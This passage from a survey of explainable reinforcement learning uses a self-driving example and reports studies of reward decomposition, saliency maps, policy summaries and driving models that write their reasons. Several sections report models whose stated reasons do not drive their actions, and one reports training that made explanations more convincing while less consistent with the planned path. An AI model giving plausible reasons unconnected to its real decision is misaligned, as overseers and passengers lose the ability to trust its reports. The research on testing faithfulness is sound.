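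The breakdown also revealed faults in a simulated moon landing. Close to the ground, the lander's choices depended barely at all on the crash penalty and almost entirely on smaller rewards that the designers had added to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. In some networks trained with HRA, the value for a speed penalty was a large positive number, which is impossible for a penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to the software that adjusts the network's weights.

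Engineers have to choose the parts of the reward before training. According to *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), existing methods either needed prior knowledge of how to divide the reward or made the policy perform worse. The breakdown also shows which goals favored an action, but not which inputs the network relied on. A network that had learned to associate brake lights with danger could show the same gain of 5 in safety, and the engineer would not know that the network was ignoring the crosswalk.

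A forecast splits an action value by time instead. The 1.5 for slowing might consist of −0.5 now, for the discomfort of braking, and 2.0 later, from 3 for progress minus 1 for risk. An engineer can compare the forecast with what happens in many simulated runs. A single safe trip past the van wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because the −1 represents a small chance of a very large penalty.

### Counterfactuals and causal models

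A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the situation that would have changed the action. Without the van, the car would have kept its speed, because keeping speed would have had a value of 5 and slowing a value of 2.5. A smaller change, reducing the risk of someone stepping out by more than half, would also have been enough, because at exactly half the risk both actions would have had a value of 2.

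Saulières notes that researchers have seldom used counterfactuals to explain RL. One difficulty is that many changes can alter the same decision. For example, a car that slowed at a crosswalk might have kept its speed if the crosswalk had been closed or if the reward for progress had been higher. An engineer studying perception needs the first explanation, while one tuning the reward weights needs the second.

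Causal models describe how an action leads to a reward. Prashan Madumal and others developed this approach for RL, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) continues it. For the van, a model might connect braking to a lower speed at the crosswalk, that speed to a smaller chance of hitting someone, and that chance to a better safety value. A program can follow these links to explain why the van slowed, and compare them with the links for keeping speed to explain why it didn't keep going at the same speed.

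*Distal Explanations* criticizes an earlier action-comparison method for lacking a causal model. But a causal model can describe the street correctly without showing why the policy chose an action. For example, a car that slows for brake lights also reaches the crosswalk at a lower speed. A causal chain from slowing down to lower speed at the crosswalk would therefore seem to explain the choice even if the policy ignores crosswalks completely.

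### Policy summaries and similar episodes

A policy summary is a short selection of clips that shows how a policy behaves in different situations. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm (Amir and Amir, 2018) selects moments when the choice of action matters most. It measures importance by the gap between the best and worst action values, which VIPER also uses to weight training states, so the van scene ranks far above an empty stretch of straight road.

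As the policy runs in simulation, the algorithm replaces the least important clip in the summary whenever it finds a more important moment. In Amir and Amir's experiments with the game Ms. Pac-Man, each summary had five 40-step clips taken from 50 simulated games. The selected moments were at least 50 steps apart so that the clips didn't overlap.

The five clips could still show nearly identical vans. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this repetition by comparing each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary and replacing that clip if the new moment is more important. The summary can then also include a less important but different situation, such as a cyclist turning left.

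Amir and Amir acknowledge that importance depends on which actions are available and on the policy's own values. Adding a foolish action, such as accelerating at full power, could make almost every street look important, even though the policy would never choose it. A poorly trained policy can also miss an important situation. As with VIPER, the brake-light policy's values might give the hidden crosswalk almost no weight, and the summary would then leave out the clip its overseer most needs to see.

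Policy summaries show clips of an agent's behaviour but don't give reasons for it. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore added a breakdown of the reward to each clip. The breakdown generally helped people identify an agent's priorities more than the choice of clips did.

Similar episodes from training can suggest where a behaviour came from. A program represents each scene as a list of numbers and finds the training recordings closest to the van scene. If a car ahead is braking in all of them, an engineer has good reason to suspect that brake lights triggered the behaviour. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), which applies this idea to language models, warns that the explanation can be inaccurate when the nearest example is far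 away. Rare hazards are likely to have no close example. Even a close match may have had little influence on the policy.

### Explaining a habit

Some faults are visible only across many decisions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that answers 10% of requests with the same song. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, so explaining one choice would miss the problem. None of the RL explanation methods reviewed in the paper lets users specify a behaviour and ask why it occurs.

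Behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning (BXRL) defines a behaviour as a number, m(π), calculated from a policy π. The number is larger when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, m(π) could be the average probability that the car doesn't slow when it is close to the vehicle ahead.

For the van, an engineer could collect 100 scenes with a hidden crosswalk and no braking car, and average the probability that the policy keeps its speed. If the average is 0.9, but 0.1 in matching scenes with a braking car, the difference of 0.8 measures how much the policy relies on the other car. The engineer can compute this by running the network on the scenes, without simulating what happens next.

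Rachum and colleagues propose adapting three existing methods to explain such a number:

- **Data attribution** would find the training records that pushed it up or down, by comparing the adjustment each record made to the network with the adjustment that would increase m.
- **Shapley values** would divide it among the inputs, based on how much each one adds when combined with different sets of the others.
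- **Counterfactual policies** would show the smallest change to the policy that brings the number down to a chosen level.

They have not implemented any of these. Data attribution covers only one round of training at a time, so it would miss a record that led the policy to collect misleading data later. Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute beyond about 20 inputs.

Rachum and colleagues built their own highway simulator and trained a policy in it. The policy first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right. After about four million steps it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the added penalties. To measure this behaviour, they picked six scenes in which a bad action led to a crash two steps later.

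The choice of scenes can distort the measure. If the car were 30 metres from the crosswalk in all 100 van scenes, a policy that always slowed safely at 20 metres would appear to ignore the van.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The most direct way to test an explanation is to remove the supposed cause and rerun the scene. Suppose the explanation is that the car slowed because of a crosswalk. If the car still slows without the crosswalk, that casts doubt on the explanation but doesn't disprove it. The policy might slow for either the crosswalk or another car's brake lights, and then removing only one would make no difference. The engineer should therefore also rerun the scene with both removed.

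Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. For example, a program that generates explanations from the camera image alone might still display "Slowing: van hides crosswalk" after the driving network's weights were randomized. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation that changes could still give the wrong cause.

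Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that testing a network by blurring or masking pixels can produce images unlike anything the game could generate, so the network's response may be meaningless. They prefer to change the underlying game so that it draws a new, realistic image. Even then, one change can alter several things at once, as it did when the Motional driver moved the car.

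Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about RL agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 had support from further experiments. Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own on agents trained to play two Atari games.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the wall, which seemed to confirm the popular idea that agents learn to aim at gaps. When the researchers moved the gap sideways, the strength of the highlighting varied with the gap's position. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. An agent that had learned a general rule about gaps should have produced similar maps wherever the gap was.

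In the maze game Amidar, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. When the researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse by differing amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed. So the score affected the agent's play, but the map didn't show how. The researchers also expected the map to highlight nearby enemies more strongly, but moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference to the highlighting.

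These tests refute conclusions that people drew from the maps, but they don't refute the measurements behind them. A map can correctly show that blurring a patch changed the agent's output, even if the viewer is wrong to infer that the agent was "aiming". The evidence comes from one kind of agent in two games, but it would be easy to make the same mistake with a driving map that highlights a van.

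Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, tested explanation methods on a larger scale. They ranked the inputs by the importance that each method gave them, then replaced the most important ones with zeros and counted how often the policy's decision stayed the same. A faithful method should score low here and high when the least important inputs are replaced. They also added small random changes to the inputs and measured how far the policy's output moved. Three of the seven methods they tested on Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a cart, show how much the results depend on the test:

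| Method | Same decision, important inputs zeroed | Same decision, unimportant inputs zeroed | Output change, important inputs disturbed | Output change, unimportant inputs disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 13% | 96% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| DeepSHAP | 38% | 74% | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| SARFA | 60% | 56% | 0.50 | 0.57 |

TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed, did best when they replaced inputs with zeros. When they changed the inputs slightly instead, the ones it had rated unimportant mattered more than the ones it had rated important. DeepSHAP, which traces a decision back through the network, passed both tests. SARFA failed both, although it did much better in a basketball game with 520 inputs.

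Replacing an input with zero doesn't always remove its information. In Cart Pole, an angle of zero means that the pole is perfectly upright, and in a car, a distance of zero to the vehicle ahead would mean a collision. Xiong and colleagues instead attribute the disagreement to the small random changes, which can have unpredictable effects in complex networks. A claim that an explanation method is faithful means little unless readers know how it was tested.

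Puri and colleagues evaluated SARFA differently, by asking three chess experts which pieces mattered in 100 puzzles and comparing the answers with SARFA's saliency maps. Agreement with experts shows that an explanation is plausible, but a policy can make the right move for a reason no expert would think of, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with the experts.

### What is faithful by construction

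Some methods report part of the policy's decision exactly, but each also leaves something uncertain.

| Method | What it can report exactly | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | The values the policy added up and compared | Which inputs produced them, and whether they are accurate |
| Counterfactual rerun | The policy's action in the changed scene | Whether the change was realistic and altered only one thing |
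| Saliency map | How the output responds to a particular blur or removal | What the highlighted area meant to the policy |
| Policy summary | What the policy did in the clips | What it does elsewhere, and why |
| Behaviour measure | Average action probabilities in the chosen scenes | Whether the scenes are representative |
| Similar episodes | What happened in those recordings | Whether they influenced this decision |
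| Causal model | Nothing about the network's own computation | Whether the policy relied on the links it describes |

Reward decomposition comes closest to being faithful by construction, but only if the policy chooses the action with the highest total value. In an actor-critic system, the critic might split its values into safety, progress and comfort while a separate network drives the car. The breakdown would then explain the critic's evaluation but might not explain the driving network's choice.

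TabularSHAP trains a large set of decision trees to approximate the policy network's decisions, then calculates which inputs influenced the trees' decisions. Rudin's objection applies here because the trees may use the inputs differently from the network even when their decisions match.

The designers of these methods can reply that an imperfect explanation can still help someone find a fault. Atrey and colleagues accept saliency maps as a source of hypotheses, provided that someone tests the hypotheses. Juozapaitis and colleagues aimed their displays first at RL experts, who can investigate a strange value. Amir and Amir present summaries as a complement to explanations of single decisions.

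Xiong and colleagues describe a case in which an approximate explanation was enough. In a fighting game, a computer-controlled player kept repeating a basic attack instead of moving on to a stronger one. TabularSHAP indicated that the main reason was an input marking the stronger attack as unavailable. Engineers checked the game's code and found a bug that stopped the software from recognising, after an attack, that the player was on the ground. After they fixed it, the player learned the correct sequence. The engineers could check the code the explanation pointed to, so they didn't have to trust the explanation itself. A driver approaching the van can't do that. Two of the seven methods were also slow, taking about ten seconds on the researchers' desktop computer to explain a single decision in the basketball game.

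## Driving models that state their reasons in words

Some newer driving models write a short reason whenever they plan a path, so they don't need a separate program to explain their decisions. For example, a model might write "Slow down because the parked van hides a crosswalk". Anyone can follow that sentence, whereas a saliency map or a table of action values takes some training to read. But the sentence can sound right and still have nothing to do with why the car slowed. Whether it gives the real reason depends on how the model learned to write it and whether the words affect the path.

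### From captions to driving models

Researchers began by collecting reasons from people. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) presented BDD-X, a set of dashcam videos of human driving with written explanations. Crowd workers described each of the car's actions and separately gave a reason for it. They might write that the car was changing lanes because a school bus was stopping. The videos last about 40 seconds each, and many studies of driving explanations still use them as a benchmark, according to *X-Blocks* (2026). The workers hadn't driven the cars and were guessing at the drivers' reasons, so a model trained on their sentences learns to write explanations that an onlooker would find convincing.

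Wayve, a British driving-software company, trained LINGO-1 on commentary that its expert drivers spoke while driving (S&P Global AutoTechInsight, *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*). LINGO-1, released in September 2023, commented on the driving but did not control the car. Its successor, LINGO-2, did both, and Wood (2024) calls it the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads (*Wayve launches multimodal driving model Lingo-2*). LINGO-2 converts camera images into tokens, the small units of data that a language model processes. A language model then uses these tokens, along with the car's speed and route, to produce a path and a commentary (IoT World Today, *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*).

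*SimLingo* is a driving model from Wayve and two German research groups. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), who developed it, warn that a model's answers can be inconsistent with its behaviour unless training ties the language to the car's actions.

### How Alpamayo learns to write reasons

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models show how developers now try to tie the two together. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the company describes a training set of 700,000 video segments with written reasons, which it calls the Chain of Causation. Each label takes four steps:

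1. Choose a clip in which the driver makes a clear decision, and mark a moment about half a second before the car's behaviour changes.
2. From the two seconds before that moment, list whatever might have influenced the decision, such as a traffic light or a pedestrian.
3. Watch the next six seconds and pick the driver's decision from a fixed list that includes yielding, changing lanes and following the car ahead.
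4. Write a sentence that links the decision to the listed causes.

The split between past and future stops the label from citing something that had not happened yet. NVIDIA wants people to verify about a tenth of the labels. GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model, writes the others and also graded a sample of them. Its grades matched human evaluators' grades 92% of the time.

These labels are still guesses about the driver's reasons. If she slowed near the van to look for a house number, the label might well give the crosswalk as the reason, and no checker could detect the error from the video.

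Once trained, the model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes its reason, and then plans 64 points covering about six seconds of driving. In symbols,

P(text, path | scene) = P(text | scene) × P(path | scene, text)

where the scene includes both the images and the recent motion. The last factor shows that the text can influence the path, but it also shows that the path can depend on the scene directly. CW-Net's final layer receives only the concept scores, so its choice has to go through them. Alpamayo's path decoder, the part that produces the acceleration and steering, has the images and motion available as well as the text. If P(path | scene, text) comes out the same whatever the text is, the words are decoration.

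Writing out the reasons takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds in a complete planning cycle. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds.

Training on reasons improved the planning. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six planned paths missed the human path by an average of 0.868 metres, compared with 0.994 for a model trained only on paths. A version that named simple manoeuvres such as "steer left", without giving reasons, missed by 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain did not require reasons. The car left the road in 11% of 75 simulated closed-loop scenarios, down from 17%. NVIDIA also reports 25% fewer close encounters with other road users, but that is a fall from 4% to 3%, or about one scenario, which is well within the margin of error.

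Better driving after this training doesn't show that the text guides the car's path. Learning to write about pedestrians and traffic lights may have improved the network's internal representation of the scene, which the path decoder can use without using the text.

NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 1.5 and, in August 2026, a much larger model, described in *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026). It offers the larger model to developers for planning, answering questions about scenes and labelling data. The model combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter path decoder. NVIDIA reports an error of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult samples, which isn't comparable with the earlier 0.868 because the test scenes differ.

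### Rewarding agreement between text and path

After imitation learning, NVIDIA trained a small version of Alpamayo-R1 by RL with three rewards. The first was for the quality of the generated reason, which another AI model scored from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. The second was for agreement between the text and the planned path. A program translated the path into simple manoeuvres and gave a reward of 1 if speed and steering both matched the behaviour described in the text, and 0 if either didn't or if the program couldn't interpret the text. The third favoured paths that were smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

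| Training | Text quality (0–5) | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| RL for text quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| RL for text quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| RL for text quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding text quality alone made the reasons much more convincing but less likely to match what the car was about to do. A reader who judged the model by its prose would have thought it had improved. Adding the agreement reward raised the match rate well above its original level, although the final version still failed the check about one time in six.

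### Consistency and faithfulness

The agreement reward measures consistency, or whether the text and the path describe the same manoeuvre. The text is faithful only if the reason it states produced the path. When developers present a model as reasoning its way to an action, the text should have affected the action.

In the van example, a model can be consistent without being faithful. Suppose the network slows for brake lights, a car ahead is braking, and the text reads "Slow down because the parked van hides a crosswalk". The path slows, so the agreement reward is 1. If the label also names the crosswalk, the text gets 5 points for quality, and the path scores well because the human driver slowed too. The model gets every reward, even though none of them depends on whether the crosswalk influenced the path.

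On an empty road, the same network keeps its speed. The text might then read "Keep speed because the road is clear", and the agreement reward would again be 1 because the text matches the path, even though the path is dangerous. The text-quality reward would penalise that sentence only if the training data contained such a scene with a label that mentioned the crosswalk.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, explains how this can happen. Some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text, so the text may only explain the action afterwards. The survey proposes that changing irrelevant words should leave the action as it was. By the same logic, replacing "slow down" with "keep speed" should change it. The quantity to measure is

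P(path | scene, do(text))

where "do" again marks an intervention: the experimenter writes the text, and the scene stays the same.

Text that fails this test may still name the right cause, just as a passenger can correctly say why the driver braked. Checking the cause requires the same kind of rerun used for other after-the-fact explanations. The experimenter removes the crosswalk and lets the model write and plan again.

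### Experiments that change the text

Song, Huai and colleagues ran the most extensive set of these tests in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They built about 50,000 training examples from nuPlan recordings, with reasons written by GPT-4.1, another general-purpose AI model. They trained versions of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, with and without the reasons, the camera images, and the data on the car's motion and route. They tested every version on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types of situation. In another test, they let the version trained with reasons write its text, replaced the decision in it with an incompatible one from another scene, and then had the model plan its path.

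| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes reasons, then plans | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Same version, with an incompatible decision swapped in | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| Plans without writing reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Plans without reasons or camera images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Writes reasons, but has no motion or route data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Removing the reasons or contradicting them made little difference to the scores. Removing the cameras also made little difference, so the table is limited evidence about reasoning. If a model can score 92 without camera images, the benchmark contains too few situations where seeing the road, or reasoning about it, would improve the score. The stated reasons might matter more at a hidden crosswalk than on the routine drives that dominate the average.

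A second experiment avoids this problem because it is based on the planned paths. Without changing the images, Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected by hand, the text still fitted the scene (it contained reasons for a left turn, for example), but the path went the other way. They also added a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's speed, which moved the end of the planned path by an average of 5.89 metres, about twice as far as that speed would have carried the car.

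Cercola and colleagues had found the same dependence on recent motion in Alpamayo-1.5. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether that model's text affects its path. They chose a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and replaced the model's own reason with five others. One described a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, another described the light turning red and called for emergency braking, and the other three called for speeding up, turning left and turning right. The planned path was practically the same all five times, and it didn't change when they removed the text altogether.

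Alpamayo-1.5 did not respond to the text even when Chembu and colleagues repeated the test with the cameras blocked, then the motion history, then both. A safe planner should rely on cameras showing a green light over a sentence claiming that the light is red, but that does not explain why the model still did not respond when the cameras were blocked. OpenREAD, another driving model, planned different paths for the five texts with its cameras blocked, so language could affect its path when better evidence was missing. These results come from one scene, so they show that Alpamayo's text can have no effect on its planned path, but not how often this happens.

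*Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed the sensor data of Alpamayo-R1 in eight ways, including fog and changes in lighting, across 1,996 clips. The path deviated by 21.82 metres on average when the disturbance changed the model's stated reason, compared with 4.13 metres when the reason stayed the same. The text and the path therefore tend to change together. This could be because the words steer the car, or because the disturbance spoils the images that both the text and the path depend on. Either way, a sudden change in the stated reason may still be a useful alarm for an engineer.

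*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) combines the two kinds of test. It measures how the meaning of the text affects the path, and it also removes an object that the text refers to and has the model produce a new reason and a new path. Applied to the van, with the crosswalk removed, the second test has four possible results:

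| New text | New path | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No crosswalk mentioned | Keeps speed | The crosswalk mattered to both, though perhaps separately |
| No crosswalk mentioned | Slows | The original text named something the path did not need |
| Crosswalk still mentioned | Keeps speed | The path depended on the crosswalk, but the text did not |
| Crosswalk still mentioned | Slows | Neither depended on the crosswalk |

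In the second result, the car may be slowing for brake lights, but an engineer who read only the text would find it as reassuring as the first.

### What training for agreement achieves

NVIDIA argues that the agreement reward makes the model drive more accurately and in line with its stated reasoning. Song and colleagues also tried RL, and it failed to repair the disconnect. Their result doesn't refute NVIDIA's claim, because they rewarded the position and speed of the planned path and the format of the answer, but never agreement between the reason and the path.

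NVIDIA's own results give the argument some support. The path error fell along with the disagreements, so the training changed how the model drove as well as what it wrote. In one stop-sign example, the text described stopping and then moving off. Before the RL stage, the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed, but afterwards it completed the whole sequence.

But rewarding agreement between text and path doesn't ensure that the path follows the text. The model can get the same reward by writing text to suit the path it is about to plan, or by deriving both from the car's recent motion. Chembu and colleagues list agreement among the rewards used to train Alpamayo-1.5, yet its path didn't respond to their five texts. Repeating their test on many scenes, with versions of the model from before and after the agreement training, would show whether that training made the path depend on the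 text.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agreement between a model's explanation and its path does harm. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what was influencing the car in recorded scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, though they counted unreadable answers as wrong. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 70.6%. They suggest that this reward penalises any explanation that doesn't fit a familiar path, including correct explanations of unusual situations. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from the path, scored only 2.3 points below the model it was built from.

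The paper presents reward design as the explanation in its main text but as a hypothesis in its appendix, based on three models that also differ in other ways. Nobody retrained a model with a different reward to test it. OpenREAD gave better answers, but its planned paths were off from the human ones by 3.97 metres on average, compared with 1.31 for Alpamayo-1.5. Across all 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths (−0.1).

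Text that matches what the car does has some value even when it gives the wrong reason. If the display near the van reads "Keep speed because the road is clear" and the first two words reliably match the path, a supervising driver who reads them in time learns that the car isn't going to slow. The false reason is still risky, because the driver may rely on it at the next hidden crosswalk.

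## Which explanations people understand

An explanation such as "Keep speed because the road is clear" is easy to read, but it satisfies premise 3 only if people who have seen it know more about the car's reasons than people who haven't. Many studies ask people how satisfying they found an explanation or how confident they feel. Those answers show what people like, but researchers have to set a task with a right answer to find out what people have learned.

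In the van example, a researcher could ask people to predict whether the car will slow at the next hidden crosswalk when no other car is around. She could show them two policies and ask which one has the tripled reward for progress. Or she could ask them to find the fault, which is that the car responds to brake lights. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. Someone who expects the car to slow because it has always slowed will usually be right without knowing that brake lights matter.

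In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too heavily on opinions and should test whether explanations change what people do. Their suggested tests include predicting an agent's next action, identifying its goal, and saying what change in the situation would make it act differently. Predictions of the next action are easy to check, but the action is sometimes easy to guess, and an explanation that mentions it gives away the answer. Testing whether people can identify goals requires training a separate agent for each goal. For every test, they recommend comparing scores with those people get when given no explanation, or only a description of the next action, because a high score may just mean that the questions were easy.

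### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, gave 100 people the goal test. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts these pills make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

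Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation. The explanations were a sentence describing the agent's next action, a saliency map made with SARFA, a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, and a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The table's two confidence columns combine the answers people marked "confident" or "very confident".

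| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar episode | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Suppose, as a simplification, that people either recognise the goal or guess evenly among the four. If they recognise it in a share k of cases, their accuracy is

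k + (1 − k) / 4

The videos' score of 53.0% then corresponds to a k of about 37%, the forecasts' 34.9% to 13%, and the next-action sentences' 28.7% to 5%. The saliency maps scored slightly below chance, but random variation could easily produce a gap that small. If everyone had guessed, about five people in 100 would have got at least three of the four questions right. 44 people did so with the videos and five with the saliency maps.

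With the forecasts, people did well mainly on one goal. Only the agent that was trying to die expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs, and 50.5% of answers about it were correct. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. With the next-action sentences, people also did well on one goal, getting 46.5% of answers right for the agent that was trying to survive. But they chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers to these questions, so they would have scored about 36% on that agent even if the sentences had been uninformative.

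The saliency maps misled people. For all four agents, the most common answer was a wrong goal. For the agent trying to die, for instance, it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues explain that a map can reveal a goal only if the network relies on the same parts of the screen that the viewer considers important for that goal. A highlighted ghost, for example, would fit an agent that hunts ghosts, one that flees from them and one that tries to get caught. Viewers have to infer why the ghost is highlighted, and they naturally assume a human reason.

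This may also explain why SARFA's maps helped chess players in Puri and colleagues' experiments. Strong players and strong chess programs have the same goal, and their moves often depend on the same pieces. The Ms. Pac-Man maps may themselves have been misleading, though, since SARFA failed both faithfulness tests that Xiong and colleagues ran on Cart Pole. We can't tell from an experiment on people whether a map was misleading or they misread it.

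People could work out an agent's goal by watching what it did in the videos, without learning which inputs its network used. The videos also worked worst when different goals led to similar play. Accuracy was 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts but 40.5% for the one that ate dots, which people often mistook for the other. A car that slows for hidden crosswalks and a car that slows for brake lights would look the same in most clips, so videos would help least with this kind of fault.

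Participants judged their own understanding poorly. They said they understood the next-action sentences almost as well as the videos, but their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower with the sentences. They rated the reward forecasts lowest for understanding, yet their accuracy with them was second-highest. With the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% when people felt unconfident to 60% when they felt very confident. With the next-action sentences, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time.

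Every condition included an explanation, so the next-action sentences are the closest thing to a baseline. Some participants said that the task or the explanations confused them, and the agents sometimes played badly given their own goals. Both problems could have lowered the scores, but neither is a good reason to trust the participants' confidence.

### Describing a policy and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether people could describe an agent's reasoning and predict its choices. Their 124 participants at Oregon State University had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of a map. Participants first predicted which area it would attack. They then saw what it did and, depending on their group,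 reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. The reward bars showed a reward decomposition, which split the agent's expected reward into parts such as points for damaging enemy forts. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. The two formats seemed to reveal different things. Eight people noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming its own side even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked its own side at random during training. All eight were among the roughly 60 people who saw the reward bars, so the bars can help non-experts find a fault in a policy's values, though most people who saw them missed it. Ten of the fifteen people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die had seen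 saliency maps, but this is weak evidence for the maps because about half of all participants had seen them.

Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. At three decision points, the people who saw both formats predicted worst and those who saw neither predicted best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. One participant tried to combine the agent's health, the enemies' health and the difference between friend and enemy, and got the wrong answer, while another, who saw no explanation, correctly assumed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. The group with both formats ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although most decisions allowed eight minutes.

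At four other decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. People had more trouble when the agent did something a person wouldn't. One such choice seems to have depended on the weight the agent gave to its own health, and everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted it incorrectly. No group improved over the 14 decisions.

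These results are a problem for premise 4. People can learn to describe a policy well in general and still fail to predict its next action, especially if they have to combine several charts to do so. The safety driver in the CW-Net tests faced a similar difficulty when he learned more about the planner but not the backup system.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found saliency maps alone and plain screenshots equally helpful for predicting a Pac-Man agent's moves. But the maps changed what people noticed. In one case, 75% of the people with screenshots expected the agent to turn left, and nearly all of them mentioned a cherry there, whereas 60% of those with maps expected it to keep going down.

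People may understand a system better when an explanation answers a specific question. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested this with simulated teams of rescue robots, each of which follows its own policy. If someone asks when robots 2 and 4 do a task, the program lists what must happen first and what may have to happen first. It includes the second list because the robots act separately, so the recorded runs don't always settle the order. Twenty-one participants made significantly more correct predictions about what the robots would do with these answers than with a simpler method that merges a separate explanation for each robot. They also rated the new answers higher on all seven scales, including understanding and trust.

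In a companion experiment with 20 people, Boggess and colleagues compared two summaries of the team's plans. One listed which robots did which tasks and in what order, while the other put a flowchart for each robot side by side. On average, people answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the list and 3.1 with the flowcharts. Yet they rated the two summaries similarly on six of the seven scales, even though they already knew their scores. Boggess and colleagues suspect this is because the flowcharts felt familiar. Both experiments compared the new format with a weaker one that left out how the robots cooperate, so they don't show how much the new format helps compared with no explanation.

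### What passengers prefer

Studies of people in cars more often measure feelings than understanding. In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations on a mixed-reality display in real vehicles on the road. Passengers saw what the car had detected, which parts of the scene had its attention, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had detected improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situational awareness (knowing what is happening around the car) without adding mental burden, even when the display gave no reasons.

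A passenger near the van would probably like to see the van and the crosswalk outlined on a screen. The outlines are useful because they show that the sensors work. But the screen could show the same outlines even if the policy ignored the crosswalk, since detecting an object and responding to it are separate steps. Cercola and colleagues found the same gap between detection and response when they tested Alpamayo.

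*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) examined how specific a car's explanations to passengers should be. In the study, 39 people used a virtual-reality headset to take three simulated drives of about four minutes each. The car drove correctly every time, but its spoken explanations varied. On one drive they were vague, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane". On the other two they named the colour of the light or the type of road user, and some of these details were wrong. For example, the car might call a pedestrian a cyclist.

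Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe:

| Spoken explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
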